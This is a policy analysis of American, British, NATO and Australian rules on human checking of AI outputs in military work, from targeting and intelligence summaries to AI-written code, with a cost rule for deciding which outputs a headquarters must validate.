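The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the first version of which dates from November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

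This wording allows either a *human in the loop*, who must approve each action, or a *human on the loop*, who watches and can stop actions that the system starts. An on-the-loop system keeps acting if that person turns away to take a phone call, whereas an in-the-loop system waits for approval.

Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the word "appropriate" still has no clear definition. A practical reason for leaving it open is that no fixed amount of human involvement would suit both a ship's crew, who may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and officers planning a strike on a warehouse, who may have hours. But an officer then cannot look up how much judgement is enough for a particular task.

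The directive is more precise about who chooses the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A specific group might be three launchers beside a particular warehouse. Every launcher of a given model is a general type rather than a specific group, so a weapon that searches for launchers of that model on its own is autonomous.

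The same launcher classifier could therefore have any of three legal positions, depending on where somebody installs it.

| Where the classifier runs | Status under the directive | What the directive requires |
|---|---|---|
| In a headquarters, sending a list to a targeting cell | Probably not part of a weapon system | Nothing |
| In a weapon's control station, pointing out possible launchers to an operator | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon | Realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review, with the operator selecting the target |
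| In a munition that attacks the launchers it recognises | Part of an autonomous weapon | The same tests, training and review, and usually two rounds of senior approval |

Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Among other things, the officials verify that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or get further input from the operator.

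The main exemption from senior approval covers autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. The US Navy's Close-in Weapons System appears to fit this description. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive senior approval in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

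The directive is mandatory, but it places limited demands on the operator. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must select the target. For an autonomous weapon, a commander authorises its use with "appropriate care" and in line with the law of war and the rules of engagement, but nobody has to approve each target.

### The 2024 lists and what replaced them

In October 2024, the White House published an AI governance framework alongside President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25. The framework classified uses of AI rather than AI systems, which makes it the nearest American precedent for classifying tasks. It prohibited some uses and listed others as *high-impact*, which agencies could adopt if they followed minimum practices such as risk assessment, testing and human oversight.

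Several of the prohibitions would have affected the tasks discussed here. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorously testing it and having trained, accountable people oversee the estimates. They could not issue intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader, so a daily intelligence summary that nobody had checked would have needed at least a label. They also had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

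President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) rescinded the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, which presumably includes the framework and its lists. The new memorandum has no list of high-impact uses. It forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. These bans protect civil liberties, but they don't require anyone to check an intelligence summary or a casualty estimate.

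The White House requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. That is closer to having a human on the loop than to requiring approval in advance. The White House mentions human oversight by name only once, when it complains that America's competitors show little regard for it. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for keeping the use of AI within the Constitution and privacy law.

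The memorandum also ordered new rules, with a deadline of 90 days, or 3 September 2026, for each of the following:

- an update to Directive 3000.09, which the department must then review every year
- a policy to govern AI in national security systems, as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies
- a classified annex on sensitive matters

The civilian rules have their own category of high-impact uses, so a similar list could return through the second of these documents. No such list for national security systems appears to be public yet.

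As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no updated version of Directive 3000.09 appears to be public. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it. Before relying on the 2023 version, the latest available to outsiders, a headquarters should ask its legal advisers whether a newer one exists.

Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum loosens or tightens control of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw it and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more cautious approach, after a period of relatively little restriction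 on technology firms. Both readings can be right, since a government can tighten control of AI companies while loosening the rules for its own agencies. On human checks, EPIC's headline fits the text better, because specific requirements have gone and the government has published nothing equally specific to replace them.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the duty of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to Liang, the bill would also require ways for an operator to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a store of reports on failures and near misses. It would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*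 (2026) reports that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text in mid-November, so none of this is binding yet.

### A doctrine in which AI may act first

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the process by which American forces decide what to strike. The document is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new edition, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report.

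According to NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, meaning a person initiates each action. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two positions don't necessarily conflict, because the chapter is about future systems and the official was describing present ones. However, the official's assurance covers less than it seems to, since "critical operational decisions" has no public definition. Suppose an AI system detects a possible launcher and redirects a surveillance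 drone toward it. The system has determined where the analysts will look next, and perhaps what they will stop watching, without selecting or striking a target.

The doctrine also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, timing and effects of strikes in their area, and for compliance with the law of war, whatever tool they use. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them.

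It also foresees AI comparing data from several sensors to corroborate information about a target. This could be a useful test, but it would not count as human validation, because no person would have looked at the evidence.

For a headquarters today, the warnings and the commander's responsibility matter most. The chapter is about possible future systems and does not, on its face, allow a unit to replace approval with monitoring now. But it shows that the human role in American targeting may shrink, so a headquarters should not assume that present practice will continue.

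### Code that an AI has written

The clearest American requirement for a person to approve an AI output is in "Accelerated Mission Software", a software instruction that the Pentagon's chief information officer signed on 31 August 2026 and that took effect on 8 September. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction classes all AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security.

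If a developer asks an AI tool to change the colour of a button in the program a squadron uses to plan fuel before each flight, the new code needs the same kind of review and security testing as code that a person wrote. If the tool changes the formula for reserve fuel, which is safety-critical, a person must also approve the change. Somebody must decide which functions are safety-critical, and that is hard when the program is a chain of small parts. For example, a change to how the program rounds numbers can look trivial even when the rounded result feeds the reserve calculation.

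MeriTalk reports that the requirement applies to AI-written scripts and automated tests as well as the main program. A team must therefore review an AI-written test before using it as independent proof that AI-written code works. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. Developers remain fully accountable for the result, including any faults the tool introduces.

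None of the five example tasks consists of writing code, so the approval rule does not directly settle any of them. It matters when staff build their own tools with AI, as the makers of the ship-maintenance platform did. Harper also reports a broader provision in the instruction, which requires parts of the department to determine the risks of each AI-enabled capability for its particular use, verify before deployment that its performance is good enough, and monitor it afterwards. This comes close to requiring them to classify uses, but each organisation chooses the method and the level of human checking.

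The instruction is mandatory within the department. The phrase "unverified input" could also be useful elsewhere. For example, a headquarters could treat an AI-written intelligence summary as unverified input until an analyst had checked it. No American rule appears to require this.

### Britain, NATO and Australia

British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The UK Ministry of Defence says this can mean real-time supervision, or control through limits that people set in advance, such as where and for how long a weapon may operate. As in the United States, a person need not approve each shot, and the policy sets no fixed minimum level of involvement.

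JSP 936 applies to much more than weapons. It requires project teams to analyse which functions to give to people and which to AI. For software that marks launchers, a team would have to assign each step (searching, identifying, comparing with earlier images and reporting) to a person or the AI. The team should also check whether the person left with the last step has the time and information to do it properly.

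Teams must carry out the analysis, but the duty does not dictate its result. A team could conclude that the software should search and identify while an analyst only reports. The requirement's main benefit is that the team must choose deliberately and can be asked to defend its choice when the project seeks approval under the policy's risk ratings. The *AI Practitioner's Handbook* (2026) can help teams apply the policy, but it is guidance, and the requirements themselves are in JSP 936.

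NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One calls for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. The other five cover lawfulness, traceability, reliability, the ability to switch a system off, and the reduction of bias. The principles are political commitments that each country puts into practice through its own rules, so they don't specify which outputs a NATO headquarters should check.

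Australia has less settled doctrine. A second article on The Cove compares the American, British and NATO formulas and finds that they rest on the same body of law. It offers five draft procedures for units because Australia's formal doctrine process has not yet produced its own. Drafts on a professional-education site have no authority, but an Australian unit could make similar procedures binding on its staff by adopting them as local orders.

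These differences affect coalitions. British and American officers might use the same launcher-marking tool in one headquarters, but only the British team would be bound by a public rule to analyse the division of work. The simplest solution is to apply the stricter requirement to the shared output, since a targeting cell is unlikely to track which country's rules governed each mark.

### The analysis that comes before a strike

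Critics argue that weapons rules leave the analysis and recommendations before a strike largely unregulated. Rosen and Anderson-Samways made a version of this argument about Directive 3000.09, and the directive's text partly supports them. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it seems not to cover a stand-alone tool that summarises reports or ranks possible targets.

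The Department of Defense directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets, point them out to operators or prioritise selected targets. The directive therefore regulates these functions when they are part of a weapon system, but probably not when they run on a headquarters computer, even if the software and its errors are identical.

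What the directive covers depends largely on the meaning of "weapon system", for which it refers readers to the department's dictionary. The dictionary defines the term as one or more weapons together with all related equipment, services and people needed for self-sufficiency. A lawyer could argue that targeting software is part of the equipment a modern missile needs, but it would be much harder to argue this about a general chatbot that summarises the day's reports.

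Some researchers want to close the gap by changing the definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, proposes counting software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions. In a letter about the planned revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. His question covers both weapons and systems that recommend targets.

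There are reasons to be cautious about widening the definition of a weapon. If it covered every tool that influences a strike, it could grow to include weather forecasts and maps, leaving reviewers less time for the software most likely to kill someone. A person also stands between a recommendation and a strike, unlike with a munition that chooses its own target.

Bringing recommendation software under the directive would also change less than its supporters might hope. It would help by requiring realistic testing against an adaptive enemy, a clear display and trained operators. But the semi-autonomous category requires only that an operator select the target. In the earlier warehouse example, the officer's choice of target would satisfy the directive, even though the mistake first appeared two documents earlier.

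Other rules do apply to this earlier work. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Britain and Australia, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. These duties fall on people, whatever software they use, but do not specify how far an officer may rely on a mark that nobody has checked. An officer with two minutes may also be unable to make checks that would be feasible in an hour.

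A 2021 Pentagon memorandum also sets out six tenets for responsible AI. They cover analysis tools as well as weapons and call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review of their use by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body. The GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four officials reported that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

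Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained the results to KJZZ by describing the tenets as "a memo" and "not a department instruction", though the department had signalled that its staff should implement them. The office that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

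The gap in the rules is therefore narrower than claimed. In Britain, JSP 936 covers much of the analysis before a strike, as do general duties in the United States. But neither country's public rules require a named person to check an AI summary, mark or recommendation against its evidence before the next user relies on it. The person responsible for the decision to strike may never see the original evidence.

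### Which of the five tasks the rules settle

The table lists the decisions that the public rules require a human to make and the questions they leave to a headquarters. Rules of engagement, classified orders and local instructions may require further human decisions.

| Task | What the rules fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Post-flight report | No approval specific to AI, though ordinary aviation rules may require a signature for faults | Who compares the text with the crew's notes |
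| Daily intelligence summary | In Britain, a label on AI-made products and an analysis of who does what; in the United States, no public equivalent since the 2024 lists went | Whether anyone opens the source reports |
| Marking possible launchers | An operator selects the target if the software is part of a semi-autonomous weapon | Who checks a list made in a headquarters, and whether anyone searches the unmarked images |
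| Proposing courses of action | The commander remains responsible for the plan | How thoroughly the staff test each option |
| Nominating a target | Whoever decides on the attack must take feasible steps to verify the target | How much of the evidence that person must see, and how much may come from AI |

Only target nomination comes close to having a required human check, and even there the duty applies to the attack rather than to the nomination. An officer who received forty AI nominations could reject thirty unread and examine the other ten properly without breaking any of these rules. No rule would require anyone to check whether one of the thirty was a real launcher.

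Each line on the task list should name the rule that applies, its version and date, and the exact act it requires, such as "an officer selects each target". An entry of only "human in the loop" is too vague, since people use the phrase for starting an action as well as for approving one. The date matters because the American directive is due to be replaced and then reviewed every year. When a new version appears, staff can find the affected lines and change them without rating every task again. If the new version requires less than the old one, the headquarters can keep the stricter check as its own order.

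## Deciding which tasks need mandatory human validation

The public rules leave most of the checking to the headquarters, so it has to give each line on its task list a *validation class*, the level of checking that the outputs must get. There are four classes:

- *AI not used.* A person does the task without relying on AI output.
- *Every output checked.* A named person validates each output before the next user relies on it.
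- *A sample checked.* A person validates a randomly chosen share of the outputs, and the rest go forward unchecked.
- *Results monitored.* Nobody routinely checks single outputs, but the unit tracks corrections, complaints and accidents, and investigates if they increase.

If every task requires human validation as a precaution, an analyst may have to approve two hundred leave forms a day. That leaves less time to look at launchers, and the analyst will probably start approving the forms unread.

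### A matrix made for software teams

The nearest published scheme comes from civilian project management. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a "Human–AI Integration Framework" in which a team gives each task four ratings:

- *Structuredness* is how well the team can define the inputs, limits and expected output.
- *Verifiability* is how feasible it is to check the output.
- *Consequence of error* runs from low, for an internal mistake that someone can correct, to high, for legal, financial, safety or reputational damage.
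- *Demonstrated capability* is how well the AI has done this type of task for this team. It can be unproven, emerging, established or mature.

The ratings place each task in one of four tiers or rule out AI use, which Bara calls "AI-restricted". In Tier 1 a person does the work with some help from AI. In Tier 2 the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before delivery. Tier 3 replaces full review with sampling and automated checks. In Tier 4 the AI works alone within set limits, while people monitor those limits and carry out occasional audits.

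| Structuredness, verifiability and capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
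| Low structuredness or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Capability unproven | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | AI-restricted |

Tier 2 corresponds to checking every output, Tier 3 to checking a sample, and Tier 4 to monitoring results. Tier 1 has no separate check because Bara treats checking as part of the person's own work. That is too loose for a headquarters, since an analyst who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into her own report has used an AI output and should check it against the evidence like any other AI output.

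The most useful part of HAIF is its rule that an AI system starts as unproven on any type of task it has never done for the team, however well it performs elsewhere. Its rating can rise only on evidence from that task. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) supports this rule with tests of four language models on six kinds of financial document work. One model got 92.7% of its answers right overall, but only 31.9% when it had to reconcile an account's closing balance with its transactions. A good demonstration also proved little, since 57 of 72 combinations of task, model and set-up produced one error-free run on one case, but only 32 of those also met a stricter standard that included accuracy across repeated runs.

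Two cells of the matrix cause trouble in military use. One covers high-consequence work with an unproven tool, which is AI-restricted, yet a tool can be proven only by using it for that work. Applied literally, this rule would keep launcher-marking software out of use for ever. A unit can avoid this by running the software in the background while analysts work as before, then comparing the results. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends starting this way and calls it "shadow mode".

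The matrix also bans AI from high-consequence tasks whose outputs are hard to verify, which would rule out proposing courses of action for a land campaign. That seems too strict, because staff can verify a plan's fuel requirements and timing even if they cannot verify its assumptions about the enemy. Splitting the task would let staff use AI for the parts they can verify.

Bara did not design HAIF for defence, and nobody appears to have tested it in the field. Its only demonstration is an invented two-week project by a six-person software team, and Bara describes the thresholds as estimates that still need calibration. Even in that example, a documentation update and a data-migration script get looser tiers than the matrix's only row for emerging capability would give them. Real teams with deadlines would presumably deviate from it more. HAIF is therefore a sensible list of questions to ask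 about a task, but its tiers have not been shown to prevent errors.

### What a check is worth

If the worst credible result is lost time or money, a headquarters can compare the cost of checking with the loss that checking prevents. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that an output contains an error that matters, *d* is the share of those errors the check catches, *L* is the average loss from an error that gets through, and *c* is the resources the check uses, including time lost to delay. Staff hours are a convenient unit for *L* and *c*.

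The rule comes from comparing the expected loss on each output with and without a check. Without a check, the unit expects to lose p × L. With one, it expects to lose c plus p × (1 − d) × L from the errors that the checker misses. Checking is therefore worthwhile when c is less than p × d × L, the expected loss that it prevents. Lonkar derives an equivalent rule for financial documents. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the simpler textbook version, which assumes that a check catches every error, so checking is worthwhile when p exceeds c / L.

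The figures in the next two cases are invented. In the first, an AI tool writes a daily intelligence summary that staff use only as background. Each summary has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, and an error wastes 40 staff hours on average. A check takes 15 minutes and catches 60% of these errors.

0.02 × 0.6 × 40 = 0.48 hours saved, against 0.25 hours spent

An analyst should therefore check every summary. In the second case, the tool fills in the routine details of a post-flight report. Errors are more common, at 5%, and a check catches 80% of them, but a clerk needs only an hour to correct each error. Each check takes six minutes.

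0.05 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.04 hours saved, against 0.1 hours spent

Checking every report would cost more than twice what it saved, even though the reports contain errors more often than the summaries do.

Strictly applied, the rule requires the unit to check every report or none. But the unit needs to know if *p* changes, which is a reason to check a sample. Checking one report in ten takes an average of 36 seconds per report produced, and shows whether the error rate is still well below 12.5%, the point at which checking every report would become worthwhile. Bara suggests that teams without historical data start by sampling 20% of outputs and reduce the share as the error rate settles.

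The result for the summary could change if the check catches fewer serious errors than assumed. In fifteen minutes, the analyst can open the sources of the main claims but can't read 200 reports, so they will miss most omissions. If the check caught only 30% of serious errors, it would save 0.24 hours, slightly less than the 0.25 hours it takes. Dropping the check would then save time, but only because the check catches too few errors. Before dropping it, a unit should see whether it can improve the check, for example by having the tool link each sentence to its source. The unit must also measure *d* instead of relying on a planned figure.

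Delay can also change whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose six planners cannot start work until the analyst has finished checking. Their waiting adds 1.5 hours, which brings the total staff time to 1.75 hours and makes the check look wasteful. Checking before the planners arrive would avoid this. In a busy office, each minute spent reviewing one output also holds up everything else waiting for the same reviewer, which *Queue & AI* (2026) models as a congestion cost. As the queue grows, an output needs a higher chance of error before it is worth reviewing. A checker who falls behind may therefore have good reason to check less, which is an argument for deciding in advance which checks are mandatory.

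A tool's stated confidence can reduce the amount of human review if it helps reviewers choose which outputs to check. Ahuja calculated how much output people would have to review to keep the remaining errors within 1%. When tools stated no confidence, people had to review all of it, because they had no basis for skipping anything. When tools had to cite sources and state their confidence, the share to review fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit on new cases in 17 of 20 configurations.

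However, the benefit depends on the task. When the models summarised long documents, about 96% of their claims were correct, but their confidence was almost useless for finding the incorrect ones. It ranked a correct claim above an incorrect one only about 52% of the time. The study was small and used clean financial documents, and the researchers calculated the review figures instead of observing reviewers. Still, a headquarters should not let analysts skip the "confident" parts of an intelligence summary unless its own tests show that confidence helps identify errors in those summaries.

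### Where the rule cannot decide alone

The most obvious difficulty with the rule is how to count deaths. To apply it to a strike, someone has to express a life in staff hours, and the answer depends on the number they pick. Suppose a headquarters counts a wrongful death as 100,000 hours. If a 15-minute check catches 60% of errors, it is worth the time whenever the chance of a fatal error exceeds about one in 240,000. To show that the true rate is lower, the unit would need roughly 720,000 trials without a fatal error, more than any unit will ever run. A lower value for a life would change these figures, but it would still be a poor basis for skipping a 15-minute check.

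Averages can also hide a deadly error behind good performance elsewhere. For financial systems, Lonkar sets separate limits on critical errors, such as recording a payment as a receipt. A system that exceeds such a limit cannot run without human review, whatever its overall score. Gao and Huang (2026) go further in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, a study of which civilian jobs AI could automate. They give an automation score of zero to any activity that could injure or kill someone if the AI failed, however capable the AI is, and they give each task the lowest score among its activities. If four harmless activities score 1 and a potentially fatal one scores 0, the task scores 0, even though the average is 0.8. Likewise, a tool that gathers, formats, translates and files evidence before nominating a target should get the class that nomination needs.

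Gao and Huang chose their thresholds by judgement, so their matrix illustrates the principle but does not prove it. Four language models scored the activities for risk, and human experts then rated a sample. On the activities where the models disagreed most, experts in risk and management gave scores that were on average 0.35 points higher than the models' scores on a five-point scale. A headquarters that asks a chatbot to rate harm may therefore get ratings that are too low.

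The law can also require judgement however much time or effort a check takes. An officer's duty to verify a target still applies even if a calculation shows that verification wastes twelve minutes.

The rule also needs a value for *p*, which may be unknown or out of date. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, the Maven system correctly identified about 60% of objects in imagery, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since then, but a figure measured in clear weather may still be wrong when the weather changes.

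When a tool's error rate, *p*, is uncertain, overestimating it is safer than underestimating it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) presents a model of checking. In its worked example, a worker who assumes a tenth of the true error rate loses 33.5 minutes per task, once later repairs are counted. A worker who assumes ten times the true rate loses about seven minutes in unnecessary checking. Lijo also tested AI reviewers. When told that the drafting tool's error rate was a tenth of its true value, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they knew the true rate. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. People may react differently.

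Estimating an unknown *p* takes time. For the background summary, checking is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a serious error drops below about 1%. At one summary a day, the unit would need more than nine months of checked and faultless summaries to show with 95% confidence that the chance is that low, and the supplier may replace the model before then.

### Outputs that always need a check

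These difficulties are concentrated in a few kinds of work. The six kinds listed below are this report's own proposal. A person should check every AI output in them, whatever the measured error rate.

**Identifying people or objects for attack.** A wrong identification can kill someone who had no part in the fighting. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. The Maven software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told reporters that they were farm labourers on their way home, though the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The software was apparently right that a vehicle was there, but more accurate detection would not have shown who was inside. A person therefore has to check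 both that the vehicle exists and what makes it a lawful target.

**Estimating civilian harm.** Before a strike, a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. If the software estimates two deaths because it treats a school as an office, everyone can follow the procedure and still approve an unlawful attack. The error rate is hard to measure because the attacker often cannot count the dead afterwards. A checker should ask what the building is for, who uses it at that hour, and how old the information is. The American framework that required testing and trained oversight of these estimates is no longer in force, which makes a local rule more important.

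When a unit decides whom to detain, an AI tool might match a face to a watch list or score a person as a likely fighter. If the tool is wrong, an innocent person may spend months in custody with little chance to find out why. The error may never appear in the unit's statistics, because there is no definitive record of which detainees were dangerous. The checker should see the underlying evidence and record a reason for the detention that would make sense without the score.

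**Medical triage.** Triage sorts casualties by how urgently they need treatment. A wrong category can kill, but so can the delay if every casualty has to wait for a doctor to approve the software's ranking. Medics can see casualties in the order the software ranks them, but no casualty should be categorised as "can wait" or "beyond help" until a medic has examined them. If there are too many casualties for that, the medical commander has to decide openly how to use the software, as with any other shortage.

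**Intelligence judgements passed on without their sources** need human validation before they are sent. In the earlier warehouse example, nobody who read only the summary could see the resident's doubts. The analyst who can still open the original report is the last person able to make an easy and effective check. The check can happen later if the source is sent with the judgement and the next user is able to read it and has the time.

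Other forces have good reason to adopt the American rule that a person must approve changes to safety-critical code. One wrong line in a fuel program can affect every flight that uses it, so a single review protects many crews. Automated tests catch many faults, but an AI tool that gets a requirement wrong in the code can repeat the error in the test.

Generating courses of action is not on the list of tasks that need mandatory human validation, because a planner can safely discard most of a tool's suggestions. The headquarters should check every option that reaches the commander, but nobody needs to study all 300 that the software generated, provided the headquarters has tested how the software chooses among them.

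A mandatory check also limits how much a force can do. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the 2026 war, or about 340 a day. If validating one target took an hour, keeping that pace would require 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A headquarters with ten analysts could strike fewer targets or spend less time validating each one. Bara says that a team without enough reviewers should change the plan rather than the validation. That advice is harder to follow in a war than in a software company, but it is still right for targets that can wait a day.

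### Language models in targeting

Harvey would never let a language model's output carry decisive weight in a targeting decision, even if it had been checked, because a model that generates text by probability can always produce a fluent falsehood and cannot detect when it has done so. Better models make these errors less often but still make them, and the improvement may tempt people to stop verifying. Elsewhere he recommends more verification when the stakes are higher, so his position on targeting is a deliberate exception.

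One way to apply his test is to remove the model's output from the target file and ask whether the remaining evidence would still justify the strike. If a language model found three reports about a warehouse and an officer read all three, the decision is based on the reports, and the model only saved the officer from searching for them. If the file depends on the model's statement that the reports "indicate a launch site", it fails the test, even if an officer has approved that statement.

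The main reply is that people also make terrible mistakes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. The site had once been part of a neighbouring military compound. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so accounts of the cause rely on officials and leaks.

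Several of those accounts blame people. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports a similar view from former military officials and others, and argues that AI could have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, lists heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures, along with outdated intelligence and compressed timelines. It adds that nothing published shows an AI system deciding to attack the school.

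The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a report that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. American doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, to check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

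Minab therefore weakens the claim that putting a person in the process makes it safe, because the people already in it were apparently reviewing the building against the same outdated record. It also strengthens the case for a mandatory check against current evidence from outside the target file. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that looking for a single AI mistake is too narrow, because these systems can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. That seems plausible here, since a faster system leaves people less time to question an old database entry.

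Albergotti's argument for AI is also compatible with mandatory validation. Software that compares new images with old ones could alert a checker to a newly built playground. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using AI to raise doubts about a target is much safer than using it to resolve them, as long as nobody treats the absence of an alert as approval.

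Delay is a better objection to mandatory checks, because a launcher can fire while an analyst studies a photograph. The cost rule becomes useful again if both sides of the comparison are attacks and deaths. In the earlier example, the software flagged 293 tiles, of which 95 contained launchers. Suppose that checking takes an hour and 5% of the launchers fire during that time. About five launchers would fire during the check, while striking every flagged tile unchecked would mean 198 attacks on places with no launcher. Five launches against a crowded base could kill more people than many of those attacks, so these counts alone are not enough to decide whether to check. They are still a reason to spend money on faster checks and to move people away from likely targets while the checks go on.

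The objection is weak for a building that has stood in the same place for years. A headquarters should therefore ask how long each type of target will stay in place, and should not rush the check on a warehouse because a launcher might move. Harvey's limit on language models is worth adopting for both fixed and moving targets. The models can still search, translate and draft, and the officer loses only the option of striking on the basis of a model's output alone.

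### Approval in advance for missile defence

A few defensive weapons leave no time to check individual outputs. A missile flying at 300 metres per second reaches a ship 50 seconds after being detected 15 kilometres away. If six arrive together, an officer cannot study each track, decide and still leave time for the defences to work.

A person can approve the conditions for firing before the attack starts. The captain might allow the system to fire automatically under these limits:

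- *Time:* for the next four hours, or until the ship leaves the area.
- *Place:* within ten kilometres of the ship, and outside the corridor that civilian aircraft use.
- *Target type:* fast objects on a collision course with the ship, never people or anything that identifies itself as friendly.

Before approving the limits, the captain should check them against the expected movements of friendly and civilian aircraft. An operator then watches the system and can stop it. The task belongs in the "results monitored" class, and the captain's approval partly makes up for the lack of a check on each shot.

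Approval in advance can still fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Approved limits work only if the system correctly identifies what falls within them, and they go out of date when the surroundings change. For example, a setting approved for the open sea should expire before the ship enters a busy strait.

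The argument for accepting this risk in missile defence depends on three facts together: the crew will probably die if the system waits, the target is a machine with distinctive speed and direction, and the area contains few civilians. None of these holds reliably for marking launchers on land, where lorries look like launchers, people live nearby, and there are usually minutes or hours to check. A commander who wants the same exception for another task should have to show that the same facts apply.

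### Classes for the five tasks

A headquarters can now assign a class by working through five steps in order.

1. Apply any official rule that reserves the decision for a person or requires a check.
2. If the output is on the mandatory list, or the harm rating is high or very high, check every output.
3. If nobody has measured the error rate on this task, check every output until somebody has. If the harm rating is high or very high, use the tool only in trials until then.
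4. For the remaining tasks, apply the cost rule. Check every output if that pays and a sample if it does not. If the harm rating is low and the sample stays clean for long enough, move to monitoring.
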